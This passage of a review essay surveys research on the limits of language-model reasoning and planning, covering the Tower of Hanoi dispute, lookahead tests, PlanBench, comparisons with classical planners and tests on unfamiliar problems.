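Claude Opus, a model from Anthropic, wrote most of Lawsen's reply, dated 10 June 2025. Lawsen had the idea, ran the experiments and spotted a serious mistake in River Crossing. Lawsen thought Claude deserved to be first author, but the preprint server's rules don't allow it. The first version wrongly assumed that models write out the complete list of moves again at every step, which would exhaust 64,000 tokens at about seven disks, close to where accuracy collapsed. After readers pointed out the mistake, Lawsen corrected the calculation and traced the assumption to a human who had commented on the draft.

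If a model lists the moves only once, the token limit allows 12 disks but not 13. Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this objection, and their revised paper of November 2025 leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks. The limit may still matter for puzzles near 12 disks, because the prompt requires the complete list of moves in both the thinking and the answer. With 12 disks, two lists would take about 82,000 tokens. But with eight disks, one list takes only about 2,550, so the limit can't explain a collapse there.

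In the corrected version, Lawsen argues instead that models choose to stop. In a rerun posted on Twitter, a model wrote that it would cut a Hanoi solution short "to avoid making this too long". Such choices probably explain some failures. But Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first incorrect move usually comes early, around move 40 of 255 or move 100 of 1,023, and a decision to shorten the answer doesn't explain an incorrect move.

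The mistake in River Crossing was more serious. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the original experiment counted models as failing when they didn't solve impossible puzzles. The revised paper includes only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues explain that larger groups need a boat that holds four, which changes the structure of the puzzle, but they don't say outright that the larger puzzles in the original experiment were unsolvable. Their main finding about River Crossing still holds because most models already failed at three pairs.

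Lawsen also suggests that the scoring penalised models for correctly recognising impossible puzzles. This objection would be more persuasive if models could tell which puzzles were impossible. Khan and colleagues found that o4-mini, working without tools, sometimes called solvable River Crossing puzzles "logically impossible". *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which reran the Hanoi and River Crossing experiments, found that models working together in dialogue kept trying even when the task had no solution.

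Another objection is to using solution length as a measure of difficulty. Lawsen notes that the Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but each is easy because a simple rule determines it. Blocks World offers many choices, and finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the puzzle grows. Lawsen quotes an instruction to find the "minimum sequence of moves", which would have required models to do this harder task even though the simulator accepted any valid solution. The revised paper's prompt no longer contains "minimum", but the description of the puzzle still gives the fewest moves as the goal.

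Shojaee and colleagues agree that solution length is a poor guide to difficulty across different puzzles, and say they use it mainly to track models within one puzzle. They point out that an 11-move River Crossing has far fewer possible move sequences than a 255-move Tower of Hanoi, and suggest that models failed at River Crossing because the web contains fewer examples of it. This may be right, but the number of possible sequences matters only if the solver has to search. A model that can apply the Hanoi rule doesn't need to search, while in River Crossing it has to look ahead for unsafe combinations. The contrast between 100 moves and 4 could therefore come from familiarity, the need to search, or both.

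The last objection is that the experiment banned tools. Khan and colleagues argue that this forced models to write out thousands of steps by hand, and report that o4-mini solved much larger crossings with a Python interpreter. Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to study reasoning, much as a teacher bans software from an integration exam to test understanding. This is a fair defence of the design. They also question whether a model that can't reliably follow a sequence of steps could write complex code, but the evidence is against them, at least for simple code. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a Lua program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise success rate, and the program is a textbook exercise that models have probably seen many times. Still, the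 test shows that a model can correctly state a method for puzzles too large for it to work through by hand.

### Supplying the state, then the plan

A model can fail at the Tower of Hanoi because it loses track of the disks or because it chooses a bad move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tried to remove the first cause. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both with thinking turned off, made one move at a time through a program that blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. The models could also see all their earlier moves.

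Despite this help, accuracy collapsed at smaller puzzle sizes than when the same models wrote out the whole solution at once. The models got stuck in loops, returning to earlier positions and often making the same moves from there. With eight disks, they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time. As the puzzles grew, the models' choices became less like those of either a perfect player or a random one, which suggests fixed habits rather than confusion. Su and colleagues suspect that the models did better when writing out the whole solution because they could reproduce one from their training data.

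They conclude that much apparent reasoning is just repeating likely patterns. The experiment is too limited to support such a broad conclusion, since it covered one puzzle with up to eight disks, had no repeated trials, and included no reasoning model that used the step-by-step program. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the current position, and their system did not get stuck in loops. But they added a rule for each move, left out the long history and put each step to a vote, and any of these differences might have prevented the loops.

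Sinha and colleagues provide evidence that the history does matter. They argue that the models in Apple's study had the right plan, since they began by following it, but failed to execute it. Their running-total task isolates execution, because the prompts supply the words to look up and their values. When Qwen3-32B was given one word per turn and had to answer without reasoning first, it almost always got the first total right, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50%.

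To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation. When every earlier answer was correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers planted, the further accuracy fell. They call this self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text plausibly tends to follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Deleting the earlier history reduced the effect. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Self-conditioning might explain part of the looping that Su and colleagues saw, and reasoning models might loop less.

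On the same task, the longest run that GPT-5 could complete in one turn with at least 80% accuracy was more than 2,100 steps, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula for compounding errors, GPT-5's result implies an error rate of about 0.01% per step and Claude 4 Sonnet's about 0.05%, both below the 0.07% that gives an even chance of solving the ten-disk puzzle. If a Hanoi move were no harder than a look-up and an addition, GPT-5 would solve that puzzle about 90% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet about 60%.

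A Hanoi move is probably harder than a step in a running total, because the model has to keep track of three stacks. Sinha and colleagues also acknowledge that the numbers in a running total can be added in any order, so a model can work on them in batches. But these figures make it hard to treat the puzzle size at which accuracy collapsed in Apple's tests as a limit on language models in general.

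### Newer models on nine puzzles

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, repeated the approach with more puzzles and newer models. They dropped Blocks World and added Boolean satisfiability (the kind of problem a SAT solver handles), Sudoku, graph colouring, water-jug problems, Rubik's Cube and puzzles in which letters stand for digits. The six models included GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and, for comparison with Apple's results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each puzzle had five or six levels of difficulty, and a program checked every answer.

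The newer models did much better overall. GPT-5 Pro gave correct answers about 80% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%. Both stayed reliable on River Crossing as it got harder, while most of the others began to fail, some as early as level 2. Average accuracy across the six models still fell with difficulty, most sharply between levels 3 and 4.

No model was best at everything. GPT-5 Pro solved satisfiability problems at every level up to 6, while most of the others failed from level 3 onward. But it failed at level 4 of the Tower of Hanoi, where Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube. In Sudoku, only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved even the easiest level. These uneven results don't fit the idea of a single reasoning capacity that runs out at a certain difficulty.

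Utsho and colleagues take abrupt drops as a sign that models rely on patterns, assuming that real algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually. But as the Hanoi baseline shows, when each level doubles the number of moves, a model that applies the right method with a small, constant error rate will also drop abruptly. Output limits may also have contributed, because the researchers set token limits high enough for the easier levels but didn't raise them for the harder ones, and counted an answer that ran out of space as a collapse.

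### Puzzles that require search

A long solution doesn't always require much thought about what comes next, so Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a measure called lookahead in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*. On a map of one-way roads with a starting point and a destination, a search explores every place one road from the start, then every place two roads away, and so on. Lookahead is the number of these rounds needed to tell which road to take first. If only one road leaves the starting point, the lookahead is 1, however far away the destination is.

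Older tests are easy by this measure. On the hardest part of NLGraph, a collection of path-finding problems, the average lookahead is below 2, and o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 96%. DeepRD, the collection built for this study, has lookaheads from 2 to 800, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 roads leaving the starting point. In the main test, the model received a shuffled list of roads and had to give a complete route.

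Every model's accuracy dropped abruptly. The drop came at longer lookaheads for the reasoning models than for the ordinary ones, at roughly 100 to 200, and it came sooner when there were more roads to choose from. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, the full version of o3 found 10% of the routes when there were two starting roads and none when there were more. The reasoning models rarely reached their length limits, and they tended to write less as the problems got harder, as in Apple's experiments.

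In a second version, each road became a rule about people, such as "everyone that is inesam is imuack", and the model had to give only the next step of a proof. Accuracy fell even earlier, between lookaheads of 10 and 64, until models choosing between two options were right about half the time, the same as guessing. A one-step answer can't run into an output limit and has no long list to abbreviate, so DeepRD is better evidence than the Tower of Hanoi that models fail for reasons other than the length of the answer.

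Many of the mistakes were basic. The researchers read 20 attempts in which DeepSeek-R1 wrongly concluded that no route existed. In 15, it had overlooked a listed road that it needed. In five, it had missed one of the roads leaving the starting point. After such a slip, it usually continued correctly along the wrong branch. Models also failed on very long routes with no branches, where the only task is to find the next road in the list. When the researchers listed those roads in travelling order, every model became almost perfect. A good part of the difficulty therefore lies in finding the right item in a long, shuffled text rather than in deciding what to do with it.

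Training can greatly raise the difficulty at which accuracy collapses. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained small models on proof problems from a modified version of DeepRD, increasing the lookahead each time the model reached 98% accuracy. Qwen3-0.6B learned to choose the next step with 98% accuracy at lookaheads of up to 256, without writing out any reasoning. When it was trained on the full range of difficulty from the start, with the same amount of compute, it reached only about 45%.

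The small model had practised on the kind of problem that the test contained, mostly with two branches, so this result doesn't make it a better reasoner than o3. The result does suggest that the sharp drops in performance on DeepRD depend heavily on what a model has seen in training. Progress slowed as training went on, and Huang and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off at a lookahead of 51 for a model with 410 million parameters, 82 for one with 1.4 billion and 235 for one with 2.8 billion. The staged training also helped with other written problems. On one set of logic questions, Qwen3-1.7B scored 14.3 percentage points higher with it than with training that skipped the stages.

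Rameshkumar and colleagues tried to estimate how often difficult searches occur outside puzzles. In a large network of facts and in a pooled set of 24 other networks, about 99% of searches have a lookahead of 100 or less, so the models they tested could probably handle most of them. For written mathematics, they used the number of lines in a proof as a proxy for lookahead. In the NaturalProofs collection, the median is 16 lines and the 75th percentile is 32, which is about the lookahead at which the models' choice of next step became no better than guessing.

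The comparison with mathematics is the weaker of the two. A proof can have many lines but few real choices, just as a long road without junctions has a lookahead of 1. A mathematician can also use the meaning of the statements, recall a known theorem, or prove an intermediate result that splits the problem in two. DeepRD deliberately removes such help by using meaningless words and fixed rules, and the Tower of Hanoi leaves little room for it. These puzzles are a good test of whether a model can keep track of where it is and follow rules over many steps, but they can't measure how well it finds an idea that makes most of the steps unnecessary or turns a vague question into a precise one.

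Rameshkumar and colleagues also tested models on real proofs. They changed one detail, such as the direction of an inequality, and asked the models whether the proof was correct and, if not, which line was wrong. Accuracy fell sharply as the proofs got longer. It is unclear how much of the decline came from length, because the collection of proofs already contained errors and gaps, and models also reported mistakes in proofs that the researchers had not changed.

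## Comparisons with classical planning programs

Experiments with puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi show where a model's accuracy collapses, but they don't compare the model with other methods on the same problems. Planning research allows that comparison because classical planners have solved formally described tasks for decades and compete on shared sets of them. Language models did far worse than planners until about 2025. The best models now solve about as many tasks as planners do, though the two solve different sets of tasks.

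### A planning task and its validator

Suppose a package and a truck are in Paris, a road leads from Paris to London, and the goal is to have the package in London. The task has four objects (the package, the truck and the two cities) and three actions, each with preconditions and effects. Loading requires the package and the truck to be in the same city, and puts the package in the truck. Driving requires the truck to be in a city with a road to the destination, and moves the truck there. Unloading requires the package to be in the truck, and puts the package in the truck's current city. A valid plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload the package.

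A validator is a program that replays a plan from the starting facts. It checks each action's preconditions before applying its effects, and checks the goal after the last action. If the truck drives to London before loading the package, the validator rejects the plan at the second action, because the package is still in Paris. If the plan stops before unloading, every action is legal but the goal is not met. The validator doesn't need a reference plan to compare against, and it accepts any plan that works, even one with an unnecessary drive to another city and back.

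### PlanBench and disguised names

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of planning tasks for language models. Its best-known part has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 steps to solve. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of them.

The researchers worried that even this score might overstate the models' ability to plan. Words such as "block", "truck" and "pick up" connect a task to everyday knowledge, so a model might produce a sensible-looking plan without using the stated rules. They therefore replaced the names of actions, objects and facts with misleading words or random strings. This doesn't change the problem for a classical planner, which doesn't use the meaning of names.

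Models that came before reasoning models solved very few planning problems when misleading words disguised them. In Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, the best of these models, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of ordinary Blocksworld problems, but none reached 5% on the disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-4 solved only 10% even with a list matching the disguised names to the real ones, which should have closed most of the gap because models are good at translation.

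OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did much better. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap on delivery problems, where the model solved 94% with ordinary names and 52% with random strings. But it solved only 23.6% of 110 larger Blocksworld problems, which used ordinary names and needed 20 to 40 steps. Most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. The model seemed to have a cap on the length of its reasoning, which may have lowered this score.

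The researchers also made 100 small Blocksworld problems unsolvable by adding a goal that conflicts with the others. The model recognised 27 as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full plan for the other 54. On the random-string version, it declared 11.5% of solvable problems impossible. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 standard problems in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. The model took about 40 seconds per problem and cost $42 per hundred problems.

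The random-string test also changed the format of the prompt, so it doesn't isolate the effect of names. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) reports a cleaner test, which renamed a growing share of the facts in Blocksworld problems and left everything else unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with complete renaming. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed and illegal actions. A limit of 2,048 output tokens may have exaggerated the drop, since renamed problems seem to need longer reasoning.

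### Frontier models against competition winners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) is the most demanding comparison so far. It was revised in 2026 to include newer models. The researchers generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in total. Some tasks are very large, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

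Each model received the task in PDDL, along with two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. The validator VAL checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, regardless of length. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, about as many as LAMA, an older planner that researchers often use as a baseline. GPT-3.5 had solved none and GPT-4.1 had solved 20. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 tasks and GPT-5 solved 152, while Scorpion Maidu still solved 234.

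| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stack blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (paint a floor pattern) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (run an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (explore a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
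| Sokoban (push boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collect tools, tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 solved every Spanner task, where the same simple routine of collecting the spanners, walking to the gate and tightening the nuts works at any size. The models solved only about a third of the tasks in Rovers, which involves coordinating several vehicles, and in Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

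Gemini's overall lead therefore depends on the choice of domains. Without Spanner, Scorpion Maidu would have won by 204 to 200. Choosing the best of the three planners for each domain in hindsight would bring the total to 253 solved tasks, and including Gemini would raise it to 282. Because the methods fail in different domains, the case for combining them is stronger than the case for preferring one based on the small difference in totals.

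The lead of 11 tasks could also be due to chance, since each model had only one attempt per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks when random strings replaced the ordinary names. That change shouldn't make a task easier, so at least some differences of this size are probably noise.

### Did the models recognise the disguised tasks?

Disguising a domain changes its names but not its structure, and Gemini often identified the original domain in its written reasoning, for example from rules that described pushing boxes around a grid. Corrêa and colleagues found that this happened consistently in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never in the other four domains. In the recognised domains, the model might have recalled a method from its training data instead of working one out from the rules.

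The total fell by seven tasks both in the four domains the model recognised, from 104 to 97, and in the four it didn't, from 141 to 134. If recognition explained most of the success, the drop should have been larger in the unrecognised domains. This is good evidence against simple recall of the domain's name and its usual solution. It is weaker evidence that the model can plan in unfamiliar domains, because although the tasks were new, all eight domains were public before the test, and a model may use a familiar pattern without naming it.

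Some recent models still do much worse on disguised tasks. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, also tested models without a planner on parts of PlanBench. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% on both ordinary and disguised tasks, while GPT-5.4 scored 49% on ordinary deliveries, 33% on Mystery Blocksworld and 7% on a disguised delivery domain. Another language model graded the answers against a reference plan, so some of the failures may have been valid plans that looked different, which a validator would have detected.

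### Cost and missing guarantees

In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, each planner ran on one processor core and typically took seconds on the tasks it solved. DeepSeek-R1 solved 157 tasks and needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. For a task already written in PDDL, the language model usually uses far more hardware than the task requires.

Planners can also offer guarantees that language models can't: soundness, completeness and, for some planners, optimality, which means that the plan is the best possible by a measure such as length. A validator makes up for a language model's lack of soundness by discarding invalid plans, as Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in LLM-Modulo. It can't provide completeness, because repeated failures don't show that a task is impossible. It also can't guarantee optimality, because checking that a plan is valid doesn't rule out a shorter one.

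Even a complete planner can fail in practice because its time and memory are limited. Scorpion Maidu left 126 of the 360 tasks unsolved within its limits. But a planner that runs out of time doesn't output a wrong plan, whereas a model that fails usually still returns a plan and presents it as correct.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested agents on 50 planning tasks described in ordinary language and checked against hidden PDDL models. Ten tasks were unsolvable, and the agents recognised this in under 10% of attempts. They almost never gave up on a solvable task, so the problem was a strong tendency to assume that a plan exists rather than a general inability to judge. The study included older, weaker models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the figure may be too pessimistic for models that rival classical planners.

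The same researchers compared writing a whole plan with acting step by step through tools, where one illegal action ended the attempt. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of solvable tasks by writing a plan, but no agent solved more than 40% by acting. Acting was no harder than planning, because an agent could have read the task, written the whole plan and then carried it out. Instead, the agents mostly changed the state without inspecting it first. A high score for written plans is therefore weak evidence that the same model will perform well as an agent.

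### Evidence for two planning abilities

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* whether such uneven results reflect one ability applied to easy and hard tasks, or several abilities. They gave 11 open-weight models 1,040 planning questions. Some were about a single action, such as which state it produces. Others were about the whole task, such as whether any sequence of actions could reach a given state, or which facts, called landmarks, must become true at some point in every successful plan.

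The analysis borrows a method from educational testing. If there is only one ability, a model with ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

P(correct) = σ(*θ* − *b*)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a question requires two abilities together, the probability is a product:

P(correct) = σ(*θ*₁ − *b*₁) × σ(*θ*₂ − *b*₂)

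Multiplying the chances for each part gives a model with a 90% chance on the first and a 20% chance on the second an 18% chance overall. Huang and colleagues found that this version fitted the answers better than the single-ability version, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. It also fitted better than a version in which strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other. Adding a third or fourth ability improved predictions only slightly.

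Operational reasoning, the ability to judge single actions and their results, improved with larger models and longer reasoning. Structural enumeration, the ability to work out what is possible across the whole task, barely changed.

To test this interpretation, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B a verified list of the reachable states, which raised its accuracy on reachability questions from 56.9% to 70.0%. Irrelevant text of the same length as the control prompt made no difference, and a misleading list lowered accuracy. But the full evidence didn't help on landmark questions, where accuracy went from 53.8% to 52.3%. The case for a single second ability is therefore stronger for reachability than for the full set of tasks the researchers grouped under it.

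They also had the model write a program to list the states. Accuracy on the same questions fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the task or listed the states incorrectly. Across all question types, the program's list was correct for only 325 of the 1,040 questions, and the model answered all 325 correctly.

The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, so the study can't establish that structural enumeration is also flat in models like Gemini 3.1 Pro. The distinction would fit the models' failure to recognise unsolvable tasks, because recognising them requires ruling out every plan. No one has tested that connection directly.

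### Long valid plans and early collapse

In Corrêa and colleagues' study, GPT-5 wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator problem. Other experiments found that models fail within tens of steps, and one group estimated from a fit to its data that the limit is about 20 to 30 steps.

| Task | Model | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator (Miconic) | GPT-5 | 1,729 actions | One valid plan |
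| Running total | GPT-5 | Over 2,100 steps | At least 80% accuracy |
| Larger Blocksworld problems | o1-preview | 20–40 steps | 23.6% solved |
| Sokoban corridor | GPT-5-mini, GPT-oss 120B, DeepSeek-R1 | Over 25–30 moves | Accuracy falls steeply |

The results conflict partly because they compare different models and use different measures. The 1,729-step elevator plan is GPT-5's longest success, not a length it reaches reliably. Still, luck can't explain that success. If errors are independent and never corrected, a 5% chance of finishing 1,729 steps requires an error rate of about 0.17% per step, and even odds require 0.04%. The fitted limit for GPT-4o is based on an assumed error rate of at least 2%.

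In Miconic, one action takes the elevator directly to any floor, and a passenger needs at most four actions: go to the passenger's floor, let them board, go to their destination and let them out. Serving up to 470 passengers one at a time would therefore take at most 1,880 actions. GPT-5 may have done something close to this in its 1,729-step plan. LAMA solved every Miconic task in at most 1,438 steps, so GPT-5's plan was at least 291 steps longer than LAMA's for the same task. Writing such a plan is more like repeating a simple routine than searching through 1,729 difficult choices.

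Models may also succeed in Blocksworld partly because its solutions can follow a regular pattern. Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This wastes moves but avoids most of the search, and the validator accepts it. Sokoban has no comparable routine because some pushes are irreversible. Corrêa and colleagues likewise observe that models excel where actions follow a repetitive pattern. The evidence for this explanation comes from comparing domains that also differ in other ways. None of these studies varied the regularity of the solution while keeping its length and the rules constant.

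Regularity alone can't be enough, however. In *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026), the map was a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box between them. The player only had to keep moving in the same direction, yet accuracy dropped sharply once the solution took more than 25 to 30 moves. Monti, Nicolini and colleagues interpret this in their abstract as a basic limit on planning ahead, but their analysis suggests that the difficulty was counting. The model had to work out the length of a row of identical characters and then write the same move that many times, and one move too many or too few counted as failure.

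A further test supports the counting explanation. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini a planner that kept track of the state perfectly, so the model only had to describe the corridor. Performance improved modestly. Only seven errors came from faulty syntax, and most of the rest came from well-formed descriptions of the wrong map, often with the wrong number of squares.

In an elevator plan, by contrast, the floors and passengers have names, and each move includes the floor where the elevator arrives. The text therefore records the state, which a row of identical moves doesn't. *Debugging code world models* (2026) provides some evidence that written records help. Its model, trained to predict how programs change their variables, followed shuffles of five objects and wrote out the full order after each one. When the model also wrote the commands, its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, mostly because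 it wrote the wrong next command. When researchers supplied the correct command each time, it was still 90% accurate at 128 steps.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested models that received both the strategy and the exact current state at every step. In the Tower of Hanoi, errors were uncommon at every move, so a small model could complete more than a million moves by voting on each one. In Checker Jumping, most moves were almost always right, but o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time. Voting reinforced those mistakes, and the method failed beyond 11 checkers a side, even though a puzzle with 13 a side takes only 195 moves. The system solved 76% of 13-a-side puzzles when the model looked eight moves ahead at points of disagreement and the system combined the overlapping predictions.

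This experiment shows that the number of steps alone doesn't determine difficulty, even when the model has no strategy to find and no state to remember. The hard moves also differed between models, so the puzzle alone doesn't determine which moves are hard. The role of named objects remains untested. Monti and colleagues suggest numbering the rows and columns of their maps, which would test this directly if the corridors and models stayed the same.

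## Tests on unfamiliar problems

Most of the puzzles and planning domains in the experiments so far were public before the models were tested. Researchers made the problems larger or disguised the names, but a model could still draw on solutions it had seen. Tests on unfamiliar problems are designed to prevent this, but their results conflict. In September 2026, a model solved nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems. A month later, in another test, leading models recovered only a small part of one human research idea. Much of the conflict arises because "novel" is used to mean several different things.

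### Kinds of novelty and the problem of contamination

A problem can be new only in its numbers, while the method stays the same. It can require known skills in a combination the model hasn't practised, or a strategy other than the usual one. Its rules can contradict what the model learned in training, as in a program where "+" means subtraction, or the model may have to discover the rules. Some problems are new because nobody has solved them yet.

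Contamination means that a test's problems, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on much of the web, where people post and discuss test questions. Outsiders can rarely check, since most leading developers keep their training data secret. Removing exact copies isn't enough, because a model may still have trained on thousands of problems built from the same template. Each kind of test has its own incomplete protection against contamination.

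| What is new | Protection against contamination | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers | A memorised answer is wrong | The model has memorised the method for the whole template |
| The combination or strategy | Researchers train the model themselves and choose what it practises | The model learned the skill in earlier training |
| The rules | Habits from training lead to wrong answers | The model has practised with altered rules |
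| The whole task, with hidden rules | The organisers keep the test tasks private | The model has practised on similar tasks |
| The question itself | No published answer exists | Later models train on the published answer |

### New numbers in a known problem

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) changed only the numbers in a short riddle. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. If she has three brothers and six sisters, the answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers wrote four versions, with no number above seven, and tested each model at least 30 times on every version with each type of prompt.

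GPT-4 solved one version almost every time and another almost never, which its average of 48% doesn't show. Chance can't explain the difference, since a model with a true success rate of 50% would usually score between about 32% and 68% in 30 attempts. On versions that models usually failed, the most common answer was wrong, so a majority vote would not have helped.

The researchers also asked easier questions about the same family: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are. The last question has the same answer as the riddle. Models did well on all three, and the large swings in accuracy mostly disappeared. This is good evidence that the models could read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models failed to recognise that every version had the same structure, though the experiment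 doesn't show why some numbers made this harder.

The riddle also illustrates how contamination can affect results. It became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, solved nearly every version, even with Bob in place of Alice, but did much worse on a similar riddle that included both of them. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original riddle. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions, but it still did badly on the riddle with both people. The experiment shows that contamination can produce this pattern, but not that it did so for Claude, which was released only a month after the riddle was published.

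Reasoning models did better, but the accuracy of many still swung widely when the numbers in a problem changed. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59%, although it scored 97% on MATH-500, a collection of much harder mathematics problems. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning scored 94% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends riddle. The best models in the study, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged above 70% on this and two harder versions, with only small swings. The main models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the low scores are weak evidence about current ones. Varying the numbers is still useful, because an ordinary benchmark that asks each question with one set of numbers would miss this kind of failure.

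### New combinations and new strategies

*OMEGA*, by Sun, Hu and colleagues, separates three ways in which a mathematics problem can differ from those a model was trained on. They wrote 40 problem generators, covering areas from arithmetic to geometry and logic, and used programs to compute the answers.

In the exploratory tests, the method stays the same and the problem gets harder. A model might practise counting rectangles inside an eight-sided figure and then have to count them inside a twelve-sided one. In the compositional tests, the model practises two skills separately and then needs both at once. For example, it practises finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and the roots of a polynomial. It then has to find the greatest common divisor of the polynomials *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4, which is *x*² + 1.

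The transformative tests look like the practice problems, but the practised method is impractical for them. In one practice problem, the task is to count the five-letter words that can be made from three *c*'s, two *a*'s and two *t*'s. Counting the words with one, two and three *c*'s separately and adding the results gives 130. In the test problem, the task is to count the words of length *n* that can be made from *n* − 1 copies of each of three letters. Listing cases no longer works well because *n* could be any number. It is much easier to count all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that use only one letter, leaving 3ⁿ − 3.

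The researchers used reinforcement learning to train small, 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 problems for each test. The models often made large gains on harder problems of the same kind. In logic puzzles about who lives in which house, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the practised difficulty and reached 83% on harder puzzles. In geometry, accuracy rose by 31 percentage points at the practised difficulty but by only 8 on harder problems. But accuracy on the hardest greatest-common-divisor problems stayed at 3%, even when the training included problems just one level easier.

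Combining skills was harder. Training raised accuracy on one geometry skill from 13% to 69%, but gains on the combined problems were typically below 6 points. In a further test, gains reached 7.5 to 15 points for some pairs of closely related skills, but they mostly disappeared when the researchers replaced one skill with a less related one.

On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy often stayed at 0%. The one notable gain, of 10 points, came from easy cases where the old method still worked. Before training, the model solved 70% of the matrix problems that needed a different approach. Training raised its accuracy on familiar matrix problems by 56 points but lowered its accuracy on those needing a different approach by 30 points. Training on one method can apparently make a model less likely to use another that it could already apply.

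Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning may not be enough to discover new ways of reasoning. Their design supports this for small models trained on a narrow range of problems. It is weak evidence about frontier models, which train on far more varied problems, and AI systems have since helped prove long-standing conjectures. Sun and colleagues also tested four larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, on problems of increasing difficulty. Accuracy fell from near 100% to near zero, partly because the models avoided long calculations. Those models date from early 2025, and newer ones have surpassed them.

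### Rules that contradict training

A model's training can hurt its performance when the rules of a task change. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models short programs in a simplified version of C, with formal rules for what each symbol does. The models had to work out the final values of the variables without running the programs.

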